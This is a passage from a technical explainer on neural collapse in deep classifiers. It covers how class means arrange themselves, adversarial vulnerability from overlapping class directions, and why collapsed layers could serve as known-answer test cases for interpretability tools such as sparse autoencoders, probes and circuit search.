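| 3 | 0.012 | 0.020 |

The simplex frame has a larger margin than the opposite pairs with one weight matrix, but a smaller one with two or more. Garrod and colleagues proved that full collapse is not the best solution with two weight matrices and at least six classes, or with three or more matrices and at least four classes. It remains a local optimum, so training can still end there. As depth goes to infinity, and under some symmetry conditions, the best arrangement is a regular polygon in a plane. This is the softmax code for two dimensions, so great depth has the same effect as adding a layer with only two neurons.

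Early training can also push towards low rank. In a specially initialised version of the model with more than one weight matrix, directions that start with larger singular values grow disproportionately fast. In a very wide network with random initial weights, however, the first training steps point towards a simplex frame. The outcome therefore depends on width and initialisation as well as which arrangement has the largest margin.

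Garrod and colleagues found the same tendencies in a ResNet-20 with extra fully connected layers at the end. The rank of its average logits fell as they added these layers, more so on MNIST than on CIFAR10. It generally rose with width. The MNIST networks with lower rank also tended to generalise worse. Larger logits can increase the margin on the training images and make a network more confident without separating the classes better.

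### Residual connections

Most of the networks in which Papyan and colleagues first measured collapse had residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Garrod and colleagues suggest that these connections may help explain why full collapse is so common. A proof in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) supports this idea.

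With residual connections, a layer with zero weights passes its input on unchanged, whereas without them each layer needs substantial weights to do the same. Many small steps also require a smaller sum of squared weights than a single large one. To multiply a number by e^a, for example, k layers can each multiply it by 1 + a/k. Their squared weights sum to k × (a/k)² = a²/k, which approaches zero as k grows. A very deep network can therefore move each training image to any position with a sum of squared weights close to zero, as the unconstrained features model assumes.

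Súkeník and colleagues proved that the best solutions for such networks get closer to full collapse as depth increases, and that the remaining distance is roughly 1/√k for k blocks. The result holds for cross-entropy and squared error, provided that identical inputs always have the same label. If each block contains two weight matrices instead of one, the result requires weight decay to weaken with depth in all but the final layer, because the total penalty on the small steps no longer shrinks to zero. Measures of collapse also improved with depth in networks of 2 to 34 blocks trained on images and film reviews.

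The proof covers any fixed number of layers at the end of the network. It doesn't show that a fixed fraction of the layers collapses, which a long tail of collapsed layers would require.

### When class directions interfere

Crowding harms a network in ways that accuracy on ordinary inputs may not reveal. Stevinson and colleagues studied this harm with adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause errors. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. A linear layer compresses the evidence into d dimensions, and a second linear layer produces C logits. Because the researchers can recompute the right answer after any change to the input, they can tell whether an attack fooled the network or changed the correct class.

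Suppose four classes in a plane have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Evidence of 0.5 for the first class and 0.45 for the second gives h = (0.5, 0.45), and the network correctly chooses the first. An attack that adds 0.1 of evidence for the third class changes h to (0.4, 0.45). The network then chooses the second class, although the first still has the most evidence.

In general, the most effective attack from class j to class k changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to

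w_i · (w_k − w_j)

Attacks found by a standard search closely matched this formula, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. When d equaled C, the network learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

A simplex frame should be just as safe by the same formula, although its directions overlap. Every pair of its vectors has the same dot product, so the expression is zero for every class other than j and k. These attacks therefore require unequal overlap, which is unavoidable when C is larger than d + 1.

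Results on real images are less clear-cut. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output, and tested whether overlaps between the final weights predicted how an attack would shift the logits of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so giving each class its own dimension doesn't make an image classifier safe. The researchers conclude that overlap is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary.

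They also trained transformers without a narrow layer and increased the weight decay. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A simplex frame for ten classes spreads its variation equally over nine dimensions, so six suggests the classes had crowded into fewer dimensions than that, even though the layer had 384.

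## Why is a collapsed network easier to analyse?

At a fully collapsed layer, researchers know every activation vector that the training images can produce and which class each one stands for. They could run a sparse autoencoder or a circuit search there and compare the output with a known answer. No published study appears to have done this on a network that collapses before its last hidden layer, though three papers from 2026 come close.

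### The nearest existing work

Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, studied the class means of 36 pretrained models for images, sound and text. They scaled each class mean to length one, took its dot product with an input's activation vector, and chose the class with the largest result. With DINOv3 7B, a large image model, this method correctly classified 85.5% of ImageNet pictures. The errors came from the part of the variation within classes that lies along the class means. When they randomly rotated each class's deviations from its mean, which kept their sizes but destroyed this alignment, accuracy rose to 100%.

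Only a few classes compete for any given image. ImageNet has a thousand classes, but six rivals per class were enough to bring the accuracy within 3% of the full result. The strongest rivals of "leopard" include "snow leopard" and "jaguar". Avidan and colleagues liken this small set of directions to those a sparse autoencoder is trained to find, though they calculate theirs from labelled examples instead of training an autoencoder. Their models had not collapsed. In DINOv3 7B, an image's activation vector was typically 1.5 times as far from its class mean as the class mean was from zero, whereas in a collapsed layer that ratio is close to zero.

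Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, made collapse a design goal. They set a network's starting weights by hand so that it computes known texture statistics, which they chose to bring images of the same class together and keep different classes apart. They then trained the network on real images while limiting how far the weights could move, so that the original explanation would still roughly apply. Because the explanation comes from how they built the network, they didn't need a tool to discover it.

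El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, borrowed the unconstrained features model to build a new kind of autoencoder. They listed concepts such as "blond hair" in advance, rather than letting training discover the features, and gave each concept ten adjustable numbers, which are zero whenever a prompt lacks it. A decoder learned to rebuild about 1,500 encoded prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. Swapping one hair colour for another worked in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, although edits sometimes changed other parts of the picture. The method relies on knowing the features beforehand. A collapsed classifier is attractive for analysis because its features are also known beforehand, but El Harzli and colleagues did not analyse one.

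### What exact collapse does to the tail

The argument for using a collapsed network as a test case is a derivation, except for the findings credited to named papers. It assumes exact collapse, meaning that every training image of class c has the same activation vector, μ_c.

The tail then receives only C distinct inputs. With ten classes and 50,000 training images, a researcher can run the tail on ten vectors and write the logits in a ten-by-ten table, which completely describes the tail's behaviour on the training set. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) similarly explains that the network represents each class with one vector and suppresses all other information about the image.

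These inputs also vary along at most C − 1 directions, however wide the layer is, so ten classes give at most nine. In a network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the next weight matrix W has about a million entries, but the network's outputs on the training images depend on W only through the ten products Wμ_c, which contain 10,240 numbers in total.

Since h depends only on the class, anything the layer encodes must be a function of the class, so researchers can use the class labels to list candidate features. This is a much stronger starting point than they have with a language model, where any list of features may be missing some. They still have to choose which functions of the class to call features. For example, "is a 7" and "is an odd digit" are both functions of the class. When the class means have low rank, a description using a few shared directions may be shorter than one using classes.

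Finally, each class fixes which ReLUs are on. Every neuron in the tail has the same weighted sum for all images of a class, so it is either on for all of them or off for all of them. Let D_c be a table with 1 on the diagonal for each neuron that is on for class c and 0 everywhere else. For a tail with one hidden layer,

logits = W₂ D_c (W₁h + b₁) + b₂

For a fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, the tail of the network is an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a fixed offset. The same holds for longer tails, with one table of on-off patterns per layer. A layer of 1,024 ReLUs could in principle have 2^1024 on-off patterns, but the training images use at most C of them, where C is the number of classes.

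Real collapse is never exact, and *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) raises the objection that the variation left over has a structure of its own. The affine map survives small deviations, however. A neuron with weights w and offset b can't switch on or off as long as the distance from h to μ_c is less than

|w · μ_c + b| / |w|

Researchers can calculate this margin for every neuron in the tail's first layer and count how many images stay within it.

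Méloux and colleagues identify two assumptions behind the search for circuits: that a simpler algorithm can explain the network's behaviour, and that a sparse part of the network carries out that algorithm. An exactly collapsed tail satisfies the first assumption on its training images, because a table with C rows can explain its behaviour there. It may violate the second, because it could use all of its neurons to represent each class.

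Collapse also has a mathematical theory, unlike most of the features found in language models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes that theories of training could help interpretability by making its core assumptions precise and by explaining how mechanisms form. In a collapsed classifier, such a theory predicts how the activations will be arranged before anyone looks at them.

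### Six neurons and three classes

A very small example makes it possible to check every step by hand. A ReLU layer has six neurons, and the three class means are

μ₁ = (2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
μ₂ = (0, 0, 1, 2, 0, 0)
μ₃ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1)

Each class mean has a squared length of 4 + 1 = 5. The readout has no offset, and its rows are the class means divided by 5. For an image of class 1, the first logit is (2 × 2 + 1 × 1)/5 = 1 and the other two are 0. The other classes work the same way, so the logits exactly match the labels, and the table of logits by class is the identity matrix.

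The next table shows what happens to an image of class 1 when a researcher intervenes on the layer.

| Intervention | Activation vector | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Patch in the mean of class 2 | (0, 0, 1, 2, 0, 0) | 0, 1, 0 |
| Silence neuron 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.2, 0, 0 |
| Silence neuron 2 | (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| Patch only neurons 3 and 4 from class 2 | (2, 1, 1, 2, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 0 |

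Replacing the whole vector switches the class. Silencing neuron 1 removes four fifths of the correct logit, but the network still gives the right answer because the other logits are zero. Patching only two neurons creates a vector that belongs to no class, which produces a tie.

To see the affine maps, we can add a second ReLU layer in which each neuron copies one neuron from the first and subtracts 0.5. For class 1, the weighted sums are 1.5, 0.5 and four times −0.5, so only the first two neurons are on. The new class means have a squared length of 2.5. If the readout rows are those means divided by 2.5, the first logit for class 1 is

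0.6h₁ + 0.2h₂ − 0.4

and the others are 0. This holds for any image whose activations in the first layer differ from μ₁ by less than 0.5 in every neuron. An image at (1.9, 1.2, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.3) gets the logits 0.98, 0 and 0, and the stray activity in neurons 3 and 6 has no effect.

No neuron in the example responds to two classes, because the class means are orthogonal and ReLU activations are never negative. The dot product of two class means is the sum, over all neurons, of the product of their activations. None of these products can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every product is zero, which means that no neuron is active for both classes. A ReLU layer with orthogonal class means therefore has no neurons that are polysemantic with respect to the classes, and it needs at least one neuron per class. If two class means of length one have a small dot product instead of zero, the product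 of their activations in any single neuron is no larger than that dot product.

The conclusion requires both orthogonality and non-negative entries. The rotated "cat" and "car" directions were orthogonal, but one had a negative entry, and both neurons responded to both features. In the low-rank solution with ten classes and five directions, no entries were negative, but many pairs of means were not orthogonal. If each of those directions is a neuron, every neuron responds to four classes.

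Theory gives some reason to expect orthogonal class means. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) shows that, in the unconstrained features model with squared error and equally common classes, the means before centring change from a simplex frame to an orthogonal frame as the penalty on the final layer's offset increases. Jacot and colleagues proved that the means become orthogonal, and align with the readout rows, as a network gains more linear layers at its end. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues informally that if the initial weights are small, consecutive layers keep the same rank during training, so the activations end up with only as many independent directions as there are classes. None of these results guarantees orthogonality in the middle layers of an ordinary classifier, so it has to be measured there.

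The readout in the example doesn't have to come from training. Rangamani and colleagues point out that a collapsed last layer resembles an associative memory, an old design that stores pairs of patterns by multiplying them together and adding up the products. If we multiply each image's label by its activation vector and add up the results, row c of the sum is μ_c times the number of images in the class. Dividing by five times that number gives the readout above. (Rangamani and colleagues subtract the global mean first.)

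Other readouts produce the same logits. One has rows equal to the centred means divided by 5, and adds an offset of 1/3 to each logit. It satisfies NC3 exactly because its rows point along the centred means. With this readout, silencing neuron 1 on an image of class 1 changes the logits from 1, 0 and 0 to 0.47, 0.27 and 0.27. The other two logits rise because their weights from neuron 1 are negative. Two networks with identical class means and identical answers can therefore use a neuron differently, so a fair test of an interpretability tool has to calculate the expected result from the network's own weights.

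### What each tool should return

The following predictions are also derivations. They tell us what a correct tool would report on an exactly collapsed layer.

A sparse autoencoder should find one direction per class. Its loss penalises Σ z_i|v_i|, the total length of the pieces it adds together. That total is never smaller than the length of their sum, and equals it only if all the pieces point the same way. So if the decoder has no offset, the penalty for rebuilding μ₁ is smallest when the latents used all point along μ₁. In the example, the true strength along that direction is √5 ≈ 2.24. With λ = 0.2, the strength that minimises the loss is λ/2 lower, at 2.14, and the autoencoder captures 99.7% of the variation.

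If the decoder has an offset, training should move it to the global mean, because this reduces the average distance to the class means from 2.24 to 1.83. The latents should then point along the centred class means. With or without an offset, one distinct direction is active per class. An autoencoder with thousands of spare latents should leave them inactive or use them as duplicates.

Latents can't split a class into finer groups in a collapsed network, because all training images of a 7, for example, have the same activation vector. A latent that responds to one of them responds equally to all of them. But the TopK version can still miss every class direction if it may use two latents per input. It can then rebuild all three means perfectly from the six neuron axes, since (2, 1) is twice the first axis plus the second, and it has no penalty that would push it towards the class directions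 instead. Allowing only one active latent per input fixes the problem.

In a collapsed network, a linear probe for a class should reach an R² of 1. A probe for a property that varies within a class should do no better than a prediction from the class alone. Suppose all ten digits are equally common, and half of all sevens have a crossbar but no other digit does. The best prediction from the class is then 0.5 for a seven and 0 for any other digit. The property's variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the average squared error is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so R² can be at most 1 − 0.025/0.0475 ≈ 0.47. A probe that does better on training images is fitting either leftover variation within the class or noise.

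Collapse also shows that a linear probe can succeed on a concept the network never learned. When the class means form a simplex frame, a linear probe can read any function of the class perfectly. Ten digits can be divided into a "yes" group and a "no" group in 1,022 ways, and a probe would succeed on all of them, including "is a prime number".

In a collapsed network, patching has two controls whose expected results are known exactly. Copying the full activation vector from one image to another of the same class should change nothing. Copying it from an image of a different class should give that class's logits, as in the example. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs of different classes, so researchers can test every pair. They can also patch a few neurons at a time and compare the measured effect with the effect calculated from the weights.

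For class 1, a circuit search on the six-neuron layer should return neurons 1 and 2. If we use the first logit as the score and set removed neurons to zero, this circuit has a faithfulness of 1. It is also complete, because removing both neurons brings the logit to zero, and minimal, because removing either one lowers it.

The choice of score still matters. If a search tests only whether the network gives the right answer, neuron 1 alone passes with a logit of 0.8, and neuron 2 alone passes with 0.2. There are therefore two minimal circuits with no neuron in common, much like the multiple answers Méloux and colleagues found in XOR networks. Here it is easy to see that both pass because the score doesn't depend on the size of the logit.

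A collapsed layer can also test whether a circuit search is stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing a concept's examples with equivalent ones can substantially change the circuit found. In an ordinary network, the new examples may contain different features, so the change might reflect a real difference in what the network computes. After exact collapse, any two sets of training images with the same number from each class give the tail identical inputs. A search restricted to the tail should therefore return the same circuit for both sets, and any difference comes from the search method.

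In all these cases, researchers can't blame a failure on features they didn't know about. A test like this has already caught a mistake. A toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* had a dimension for every feature, but some features still shared dimensions. If the model had had more features than dimensions, this sharing would have looked like evidence of superposition. Because a fully trained network with enough dimensions couldn't have shared them, researchers discovered that training had stopped too early.

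Before blaming a tool, researchers would have to confirm that the layer had collapsed. They could also encourage collapse. *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding* (2023) derives that a strong penalty on the squared length of the last hidden layer's activation vectors drives the activations for each class to a single point. Applying the same penalty at an earlier layer might produce a cleaner test case, but the training would be less ordinary.

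### Replacing the tail

If the tail is as simple as the argument suggests, a much smaller classifier should be able to do its job. Sciandra and colleagues tested something close to this on plain networks, VGGs and ResNets. Their method starts with normal training and then shortens the network:

1. After each pass through the data, measure the ratio of within-class to between-class variance at every layer, using 5% of the training images.
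2. Compare each ratio with its value after the first pass. If it has risen, treat the layer as part of the extractor. If it has fallen, treat it as part of the tail.
3. When no layer has changed category for 15 passes, cut off the tail.
4. Attach one fully connected layer as the new classifier and train the shortened network for the remaining passes.

They applied it to 21 combinations of network and dataset, with five runs each. Each cell below gives test accuracy in per cent for the full network and then the shortened one, with the share of parameters removed in brackets. For some VGG networks, the paper lists two different figures for this share, and the table gives both.

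| Network | FashionMNIST | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10 layers | 90.73 → 90.82 (49%) | 56.68 → 56.82 (45%) | 26.96 → 27.03 (36%) |
| Plain, 12 layers | 90.47 → 90.67 (55%) | 56.63 → 56.82 (52%) | 25.23 → 26.20 (46%) |
| ResNet10 | 93.32 → 93.27 (72%) | 87.40 → 86.05 (72%) | 59.53 → 60.98 (42%) |
| ResNet18 | 93.85 → 93.57 (42%) | 88.79 → 88.89 (61%) | 62.51 → 63.70 (35%) |
| VGG11 | 93.32 → 93.37 (77%) | 84.96 → 85.04 (89% or 94%) | 57.34 → 58.17 (77%) |
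| VGG16 | 93.83 → 93.87 (74% or 77%) | 88.37 → 88.36 (94% or 84%) | 61.02 → 62.76 (86% or 82%) |

The remaining three combinations used CUB, a harder dataset with 200 bird species and only about 6,000 training images. ResNet18's accuracy rose from 48.70% to 49.17% with 42% of its parameters removed, and ResNet34's rose from 47.75% to 50.94% with 44% removed. ResNet10 lost 74% of its parameters, and its accuracy fell from 36.02% to 25.04%. Sciandra and colleagues suggest that too little of this shallow network remained for such a fine-grained task.

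In the plain networks, the cut came after the fourth or fifth layer, whether the network had 10 or 12 layers. This agrees with the finding that the tunnel starts at about the same layer regardless of how many layers follow. Changing the training seed moved the cut by about one layer, but changing the sample of images used for the measurements did not move it.

Removing the tail saves a larger share of the parameters than of the computation. VGG16 has two very wide layers near its output, which contain a large share of its weights but require little computation. On CIFAR10, shortening VGG16 saved only 12% of the computation for the whole training run, partly because the full network had to be trained first.

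Cutting a network too early sharply lowers its accuracy. When Sciandra and colleagues attached a fully connected classifier after the second block of ResNet10 and trained it on CIFAR100, accuracy was only 24%, compared with 61% for a cut after the fifth block. The early cut did this badly even though the new classifier gave the network more parameters than the original. A linear classifier can replace the late layers, but not the early ones.

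The shortened networks show that a single linear layer is usually enough after the cut, but this is limited evidence about the original tail. The remaining layers kept training, so they could take over anything useful that the tail had been doing. The cut also came early, sometimes after only 8% of the planned training, and the method tests whether the variance ratio has fallen, not how low it is. Sciandra and colleagues say explicitly that they don't assume full collapse at that point.

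One of the paper's comparisons suggests that the class means had not settled into a standard arrangement. With the new classifier's weights fixed as a simplex frame instead of trained, ResNet10 reached only 43% on CIFAR10 and 13% on CIFAR100. The plain networks did much better with fixed weights, reaching 54% on CIFAR10.

Liu kept the late layers but fixed their weights. In one version, Liu set a layer's weights to a simplex frame during training as soon as classifying by the nearest class mean at that layer had an error below 10%. A five-layer network trained this way on FashionMNIST scored 89.38% on test images, compared with 89.58% for ordinary training. Fixing the ordinary layers in all the blocks of the small vision transformer reduced its trainable parameters from 9.5 million to 3.2 million, but the attention heads could still adapt.

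A more direct test is to leave the trained network unchanged and check whether a simpler rule gives the same answers as its tail. Parker and colleagues did this with a nearest-mean rule. On MNIST and SVHN, applying the rule from a fairly early layer on gave exactly the same answers for the training images as the whole network, so the rule can replace the tail for those images, whatever the tail's weights look like. The networks trained on CIFAR100 had almost no tail that the rule could replace.

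## What does collapse hide or leave untested?

The most serious objection to a collapsed test case is that the network has done the hard part before its classes collapse. To recognise a 7 in a grid of pixels, the network has to detect edges and strokes and how they are arranged. Once the classes have collapsed, it only has to choose the nearest of ten points, which takes very little computation. Sciandra and colleagues cut networks short and found that a simple classifier could replace the late layers but not the early ones. A tool may therefore work on the late layers only because their computation is simple.

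Collapse does show where the difficult computation ends and what it has to produce. At the first collapsed layer, every training image of a 7 must produce the same known vector. Researchers can work backwards from there and ask which features in the previous layer produce that vector, and which weights cancel the differences between one 7 and another. If the layer has 1,024 neurons, they can check a proposed circuit against 1,024 target values per class instead of a single logit. But these targets cover only the end of the computation, so researchers still don't know which features the early layers use.

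They might also watch the boundary form. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 handwritten digits. The last hidden layer collapsed first and furthest, the middle one later and less, and the first least. They call this cascading collapse and the evidence for it preliminary.

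### The variation that remains

Collapse is also never complete, and on hard datasets it may barely happen. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that Papyan and colleagues, in their original measurements, found a ratio of within-class to between-class variance of about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet.

Even the small variation that remains within a class after collapse can hold a lot of information. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu merged the ten classes of CIFAR10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet18 on the five merged labels. The usual measures showed collapse into five clusters in a simplex frame, but the representations of two airplanes were still closer together, on average, than those of an airplane and a dog.

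To find out how much of the original classes survived, they used only the activation vectors and the fact that each merged class had two parts:

1. Draw the vectors of each merged class on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that keeps close neighbours together.
2. Split the points on each map into two clusters, and treat the ten clusters as new labels.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict these labels from the original activation vectors.
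4. Test it on the ordinary ten-class test set. The clusters have no names, so try every way of matching them to classes and keep the best score.

The classifier scored over 93%, about as well as a ResNet18 trained on all ten labels. If the collapse had been exact, it could have reached only 50%, because it would have had to guess between the two labels in each pair. The clusters remained after 1,000 epochs.

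Merging classes as different as airplanes and dogs was an extreme case. When the researchers used the 20 official groups of CIFAR100, which combine similar classes, bicycles and motorcycles mixed together but stayed apart from buses and trains. The structure appeared in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG networks. VGG may still be a poor test case, because Hui and colleagues found that the spread within classes did not become negligible when they trained a VGG network on CIFAR10.

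Yang and colleagues also proved that a simplified network separates groups that share a label. Its inputs form four clusters with centres at right angles, and each label covers two clusters. After some training, the activation vectors of two inputs from the same cluster are much closer than those of two inputs from different clusters with the same label. Inputs in a cluster share its centre, so the centre's effects on a neuron's weights add up across inputs, while the random part of each input acts alone. The neurons therefore respond more to the centres than to the random parts.

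The theorem requires the cube root of the number of input dimensions to be much larger than the number of training examples, so 100 examples would need far more than a million dimensions. It also covers only a limited period of training, so it doesn't show that the clusters last forever. In simulations with eight clusters, the separation between them grew with the width of the network and the number of input dimensions, but weight decay didn't affect it.

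### A shift that the readout ignores

The network with six neurons and three classes shows how a layer can keep information that its readout never uses. The mean of class 1 was (2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the readout computed the first logit as (2h₁ + h₂)/5. Suppose class 1 is "seven", half of the sevens have a crossbar, and the crossbar shifts the activation vector slightly, at right angles to all three class means.

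| Image | Activation vector | Logits | Probe: h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with a crossbar | (2.1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Seven without one | (1.9, 1.2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | −0.5 |

The two kinds of seven have identical logits, but the probe separates them perfectly. The shift makes up only 0.5% of the total variance. NC1, which ignores variation in the direction of the shift, is exactly zero.

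The shift would affect an autoencoder too. With λ = 0.2 and no decoder offset, its average loss on sevens is 0.49 if it uses one latent for the class and 0.44 if it uses a separate latent for each kind. Splitting the class lowers the loss however small the shift is, although training might miss a very small gain. Such a split would be an error under exact collapse, but here it reflects a real difference between images, so researchers can't count it as an error until they have measured the leftover variation.

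*BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports a similar arrangement in a real network, a model trained to match pictures of organisms with their names. Variation within a species survived in directions at right angles to the differences between species. The model had not collapsed, and it had many more classes than its 768 dimensions.

When activations are noisy enough, a small within-class variance limits how much information about the input, beyond its class, can be recovered from them. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) scales the activation vectors so that the longest has length one, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every neuron, and proves that this information is at most the within-class variance divided by 2σ². In the crossbar example, the limit is 0.24 bits per image for σ = 0.1, less than the 0.33 bits needed to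 identify every crossbar. For σ = 0.01, the limit is 24 bits, so it doesn't rule out identifying every crossbar.

Incomplete collapse affects tests of the tail less than tests of probes and autoencoders, because researchers can replace every activation vector with its class mean and run the tail again. If the logits hardly change, the tail was not using the remaining variation within classes on those images. Some of the tail's simplicity may not require collapse. *The Sign Code* (2026) found that in sufficiently wide and deep networks, the pattern of positive and negative activations revealed an image's class even while the variance within classes was larger than the variance between them. However, those networks used a smooth relative of the ReLU, so a fixed sign pattern did not make their later layers affine.

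### Images outside the training set

Papyan and colleagues defined collapse on training images, but test images behave differently. Hui and colleagues distinguish two versions of collapse on test images. In the weak version, every test image lands on one of C points, possibly the wrong one. In the strong version, it lands on the point for its most likely class. They consider the strong version impossible in practice because it would have to hold for training sets of any size, so even a network trained on ten images would sort all new images as well as any classifier could.

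They measured both versions on several datasets and network designs and found neither. Longer training brought the spread of the training images close to zero in many cases, but the spread of the test images levelled off well above zero. With more training images, the spread of the test images shrank and the spread of the training images grew, at least by the time training stopped.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) are more optimistic. In *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, they prove that if two classes have collapsed on enough training images, their spread on new images is also small. The gap between the spread on training images and on new ones typically shrinks with the square root of the number of training images per class, so four times as many would halve it. This is compatible with the results of Hui and colleagues, who fix the number of images and study what happens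 as training continues. Researchers who studied collapse under squared error told AIhub that they also see it on test data, but that it happens much more slowly.

Collapse on the training images doesn't guarantee correct answers on new ones. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, point out that a perfectly collapsed network could map test images to the wrong class means. They trained a small transformer on arithmetic with remainders, where good test answers come long after memorisation, and found that its training examples had already begun to cluster during memorisation. When they discouraged clustering in a network trained on CIFAR10, its test accuracy was no worse.

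Sakamoto and Sato instead link late improvement on test data to a shrinking spread within each class, but in their theorem they define that spread over all possible inputs, not just the training examples. They show that this spread can keep falling long after the network fits the training set, and that the delay depends on weight decay.

A ten-row table therefore describes the tail of a collapsed network only on training images. The affine maps also apply to any test image close enough to a class mean to activate the same neurons.

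Test collapse would also remove differences within each class that a later task might need. Suppose a network learned only "animal" and "object" from ten equally common kinds of picture and collapsed exactly on new images. No classifier using its activations could then identify the kind of picture correctly more than 20% of the time. Hui and colleagues tested a milder version by training networks on two broad classes and then retraining them on the original, narrower classes. Networks that had collapsed further on the first task did worse on the second.

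### Random labels

A network can collapse without learning anything general. Zhu and colleagues gave every CIFAR10 training image a random label and trained plain networks and ResNet18s of different widths. The wider networks memorised the labels more completely and collapsed more. Researchers therefore can't tell from a collapsed last layer whether the earlier layers detect properties of the images or have memorised each image's label.

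Test images and earlier layers can help tell these apart. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (*Memorization-Dilation*, 2022) trained networks on two classes at a time and drew new random labels for 2.5% to 40% of the training images. To fit a wrong label, a network has to move an image away from others that look like it. The further the networks moved such images, the more the test images of each class spread out. With cross-entropy, the relation was roughly linear until memorisation became strong.

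Galanti and colleagues, who introduced effective depth, found that with 10% or 25% random labels, the effective depth of a ten-layer network on CIFAR10 moved from layer 5 to layer 6, allowing 2% errors. They also found that classifying images by the nearest class mean at a middle layer tended to withstand wrong labels better than using the full network. Researchers who have clean labels and want to study general features should check both the depth of collapse and the accuracy on test images.

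### Unfamiliar images

A digit classifier may also receive a picture of a shoe. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes NeCo, a method based on the observation that activation vectors of images from unfamiliar classes tend to lie at right angles to the space of the training classes. These vectors are therefore close to zero along the directions the readout uses. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) derives a similar result for collapsed networks with weight decay, where the activation vectors of unfamiliar classes shrink towards zero and the output becomes maximally uncertain. But it defines unfamiliar classes using the directions of the class means, so it doesn't guarantee this result for every strange picture.

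Clustering each class more tightly doesn't always make unfamiliar images easier to detect. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that adding a penalty to pull images towards their class mean made detection worse. The paper's own method, which worked better, scales activation vectors to a fixed length. This also causes early collapse, so how a network reaches collapse seems to matter.

### One class at a time

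Even perfect collapse on every possible image would not test the central claim of the superposition hypothesis, that sparsity keeps interference tolerable among features that can be active together. Ten features that switch on and off independently have 1,024 combinations, but ten exclusive classes provide only the ten in which a single feature is active. In the example by Ivanitskiy and colleagues with 50 features in 25 dimensions, decoding first failed with four active features, so testing one active feature at a time would have missed the problem.

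Researchers could add two class means and feed the sum to the tail. In the six-neuron network, the patch that mixed two classes produced such a sum, and the two classes' logits tied. But training never required the network to handle that vector, so the tie reflects the readout's arithmetic and isn't evidence about how networks store features that occur together.

A collapsed layer with the low-rank arrangement could still test whether a tool recovers classes or the directions they share. In that arrangement, each of ten classes uses two of five shared directions, so two directions are always active. As in the example of absorption, an autoencoder's penalty is lower with one latent for each class than with two shared ones. If it has at least ten latents, it should therefore return the ten classes and miss the five directions. This would be a useful test of the autoencoder, but the layer would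 still not contain superposition, because it is wide enough for the five directions to be at right angles.

### Ten points and a million weights

The small number of distinct inputs makes the tail easy to describe but gives researchers little evidence for choosing between explanations. The XOR experiments showed that many circuits can fit the same behaviour. In the six-neuron network, at least three rules for the first logit are correct on every training image.

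| Rule | Class 1: h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 | Classes 2 and 3: h₁ = h₂ = 0 | New image: h₁ = 2, h₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2h₁ + h₂)/5 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| h₁/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a fully collapsed layer has 1,024 neurons and ten class means, the next weight matrix could have any effect along at least 1,014 directions without changing the training outputs. Differences along those directions would show up only on new images.

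Researchers can read the weights, so they don't have to infer the network's rule from its outputs. Weight decay also narrows the choice of rule by favoring small weights. Of all the rules that give h₁ and h₂ fixed weights and fit the training images, (2h₁ + h₂)/5 has the smallest sum of squared weights, at 0.2. The other two rules have sums of 0.25 and 1. More generally, once a layer has collapsed exactly, the loss on the training images no longer affects the next layer's weights along the unused directions, and weight decay shrinks them a little at every step. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, those weights would shrink to about 8% of their size after 50,000 steps. Real collapse is not exact, so the leftover variation could keep some of them from shrinking toward zero.

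Test images help here because their activations have not collapsed. These activations enter the tail at many different points around each class mean, so a wrong rule has more chances to fail.

The layers before collapse are harder to characterize. Zhu and colleagues note that infinitely many networks can produce the same collapsed activations on a training set yet treat new images differently. In their experiments, networks trained with three different algorithms all collapsed but differed notably in test accuracy.

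### Directions for training examples

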